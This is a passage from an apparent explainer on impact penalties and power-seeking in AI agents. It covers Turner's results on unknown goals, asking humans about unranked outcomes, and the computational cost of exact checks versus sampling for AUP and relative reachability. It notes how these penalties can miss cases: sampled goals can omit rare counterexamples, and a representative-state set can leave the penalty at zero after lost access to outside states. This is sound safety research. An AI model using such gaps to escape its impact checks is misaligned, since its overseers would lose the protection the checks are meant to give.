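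The agent could also default to keeping the current situation unless an alternative ranks above it, or to preparing for the worst goal in the set. Turner proves that even if the agent prepares for the worst, it can lose at least half of the attainable value when the set of possible reward functions is large enough and it can't learn which is correct. The same is true of every other policy. For example, an agent that must choose permanently between the piano room and the oven room, without knowing which goal it will have, can do no better than toss a coin. Learning the goal later doesn't help if the irreversible choice comes first.

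The agent could also ask a person whenever two situations are unranked. That makes sense when such cases are rare and important, but with ten certain outcomes, ranking menus by inclusion leaves 89 per cent of pairs unranked. A designer would need to reserve questions for large or irreversible changes, and would need some measure of size to decide which changes are large.

### The cost of checking

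An agent has to make these comparisons every time it considers an action, so it matters how much computation each one takes. Checking all the permutations of one goal is feasible only in tiny environments. With eight states that all have different rewards, there are 40,320 permutations, and with twenty there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Orbit majority also requires a result for every orbit, and there are infinitely many orbits.

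Sampling is much cheaper when an average is enough. Turner gives a bound for estimating the AUP penalty from n random goals. If the normalised values lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the estimate is off by ε or more is at most

2e^(−2nε²)

A sample of 738 goals is enough to estimate one comparison to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, however many states the environment has. Estimating it to within 0.01 at the same confidence takes 18,445 goals. Covering 1,000 comparisons at once to within 0.05 takes only 2,120. The gridworld agents managed with five goals because they needed to behave well and did not need an accurate estimate.

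Sampling can't establish that the same option is better for every goal, though. If m is uniform and boost allows a thousand extra slips, about 0.2 per cent of goals still do better with strike-out. A sample of 738 goals would contain none of them about 23 per cent of the time, and the evaluator would then wrongly conclude that boost dominates.

An exact test avoids this risk where the structure of the environment is known. A computer can check whether one menu's convex hull contains another menu by solving one linear programme for each lottery on the second menu. Finding a suitable involution is enough to prove orbit majority, but the search may be long, and failing to find one doesn't settle whether orbit majority holds. Relative reachability needs a value for every ordered pair of states, which is 100 million values for 10,000 states. Krakovna and colleagues call the exact version intractable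 beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states. The penalty can then be zero even if the agent has lost access to a state outside that set.

Comparing each new situation with every earlier one also requires more computation than comparing it with a fixed baseline. Over 1,000 steps, it takes about 500,000 comparisons instead of 1,000.
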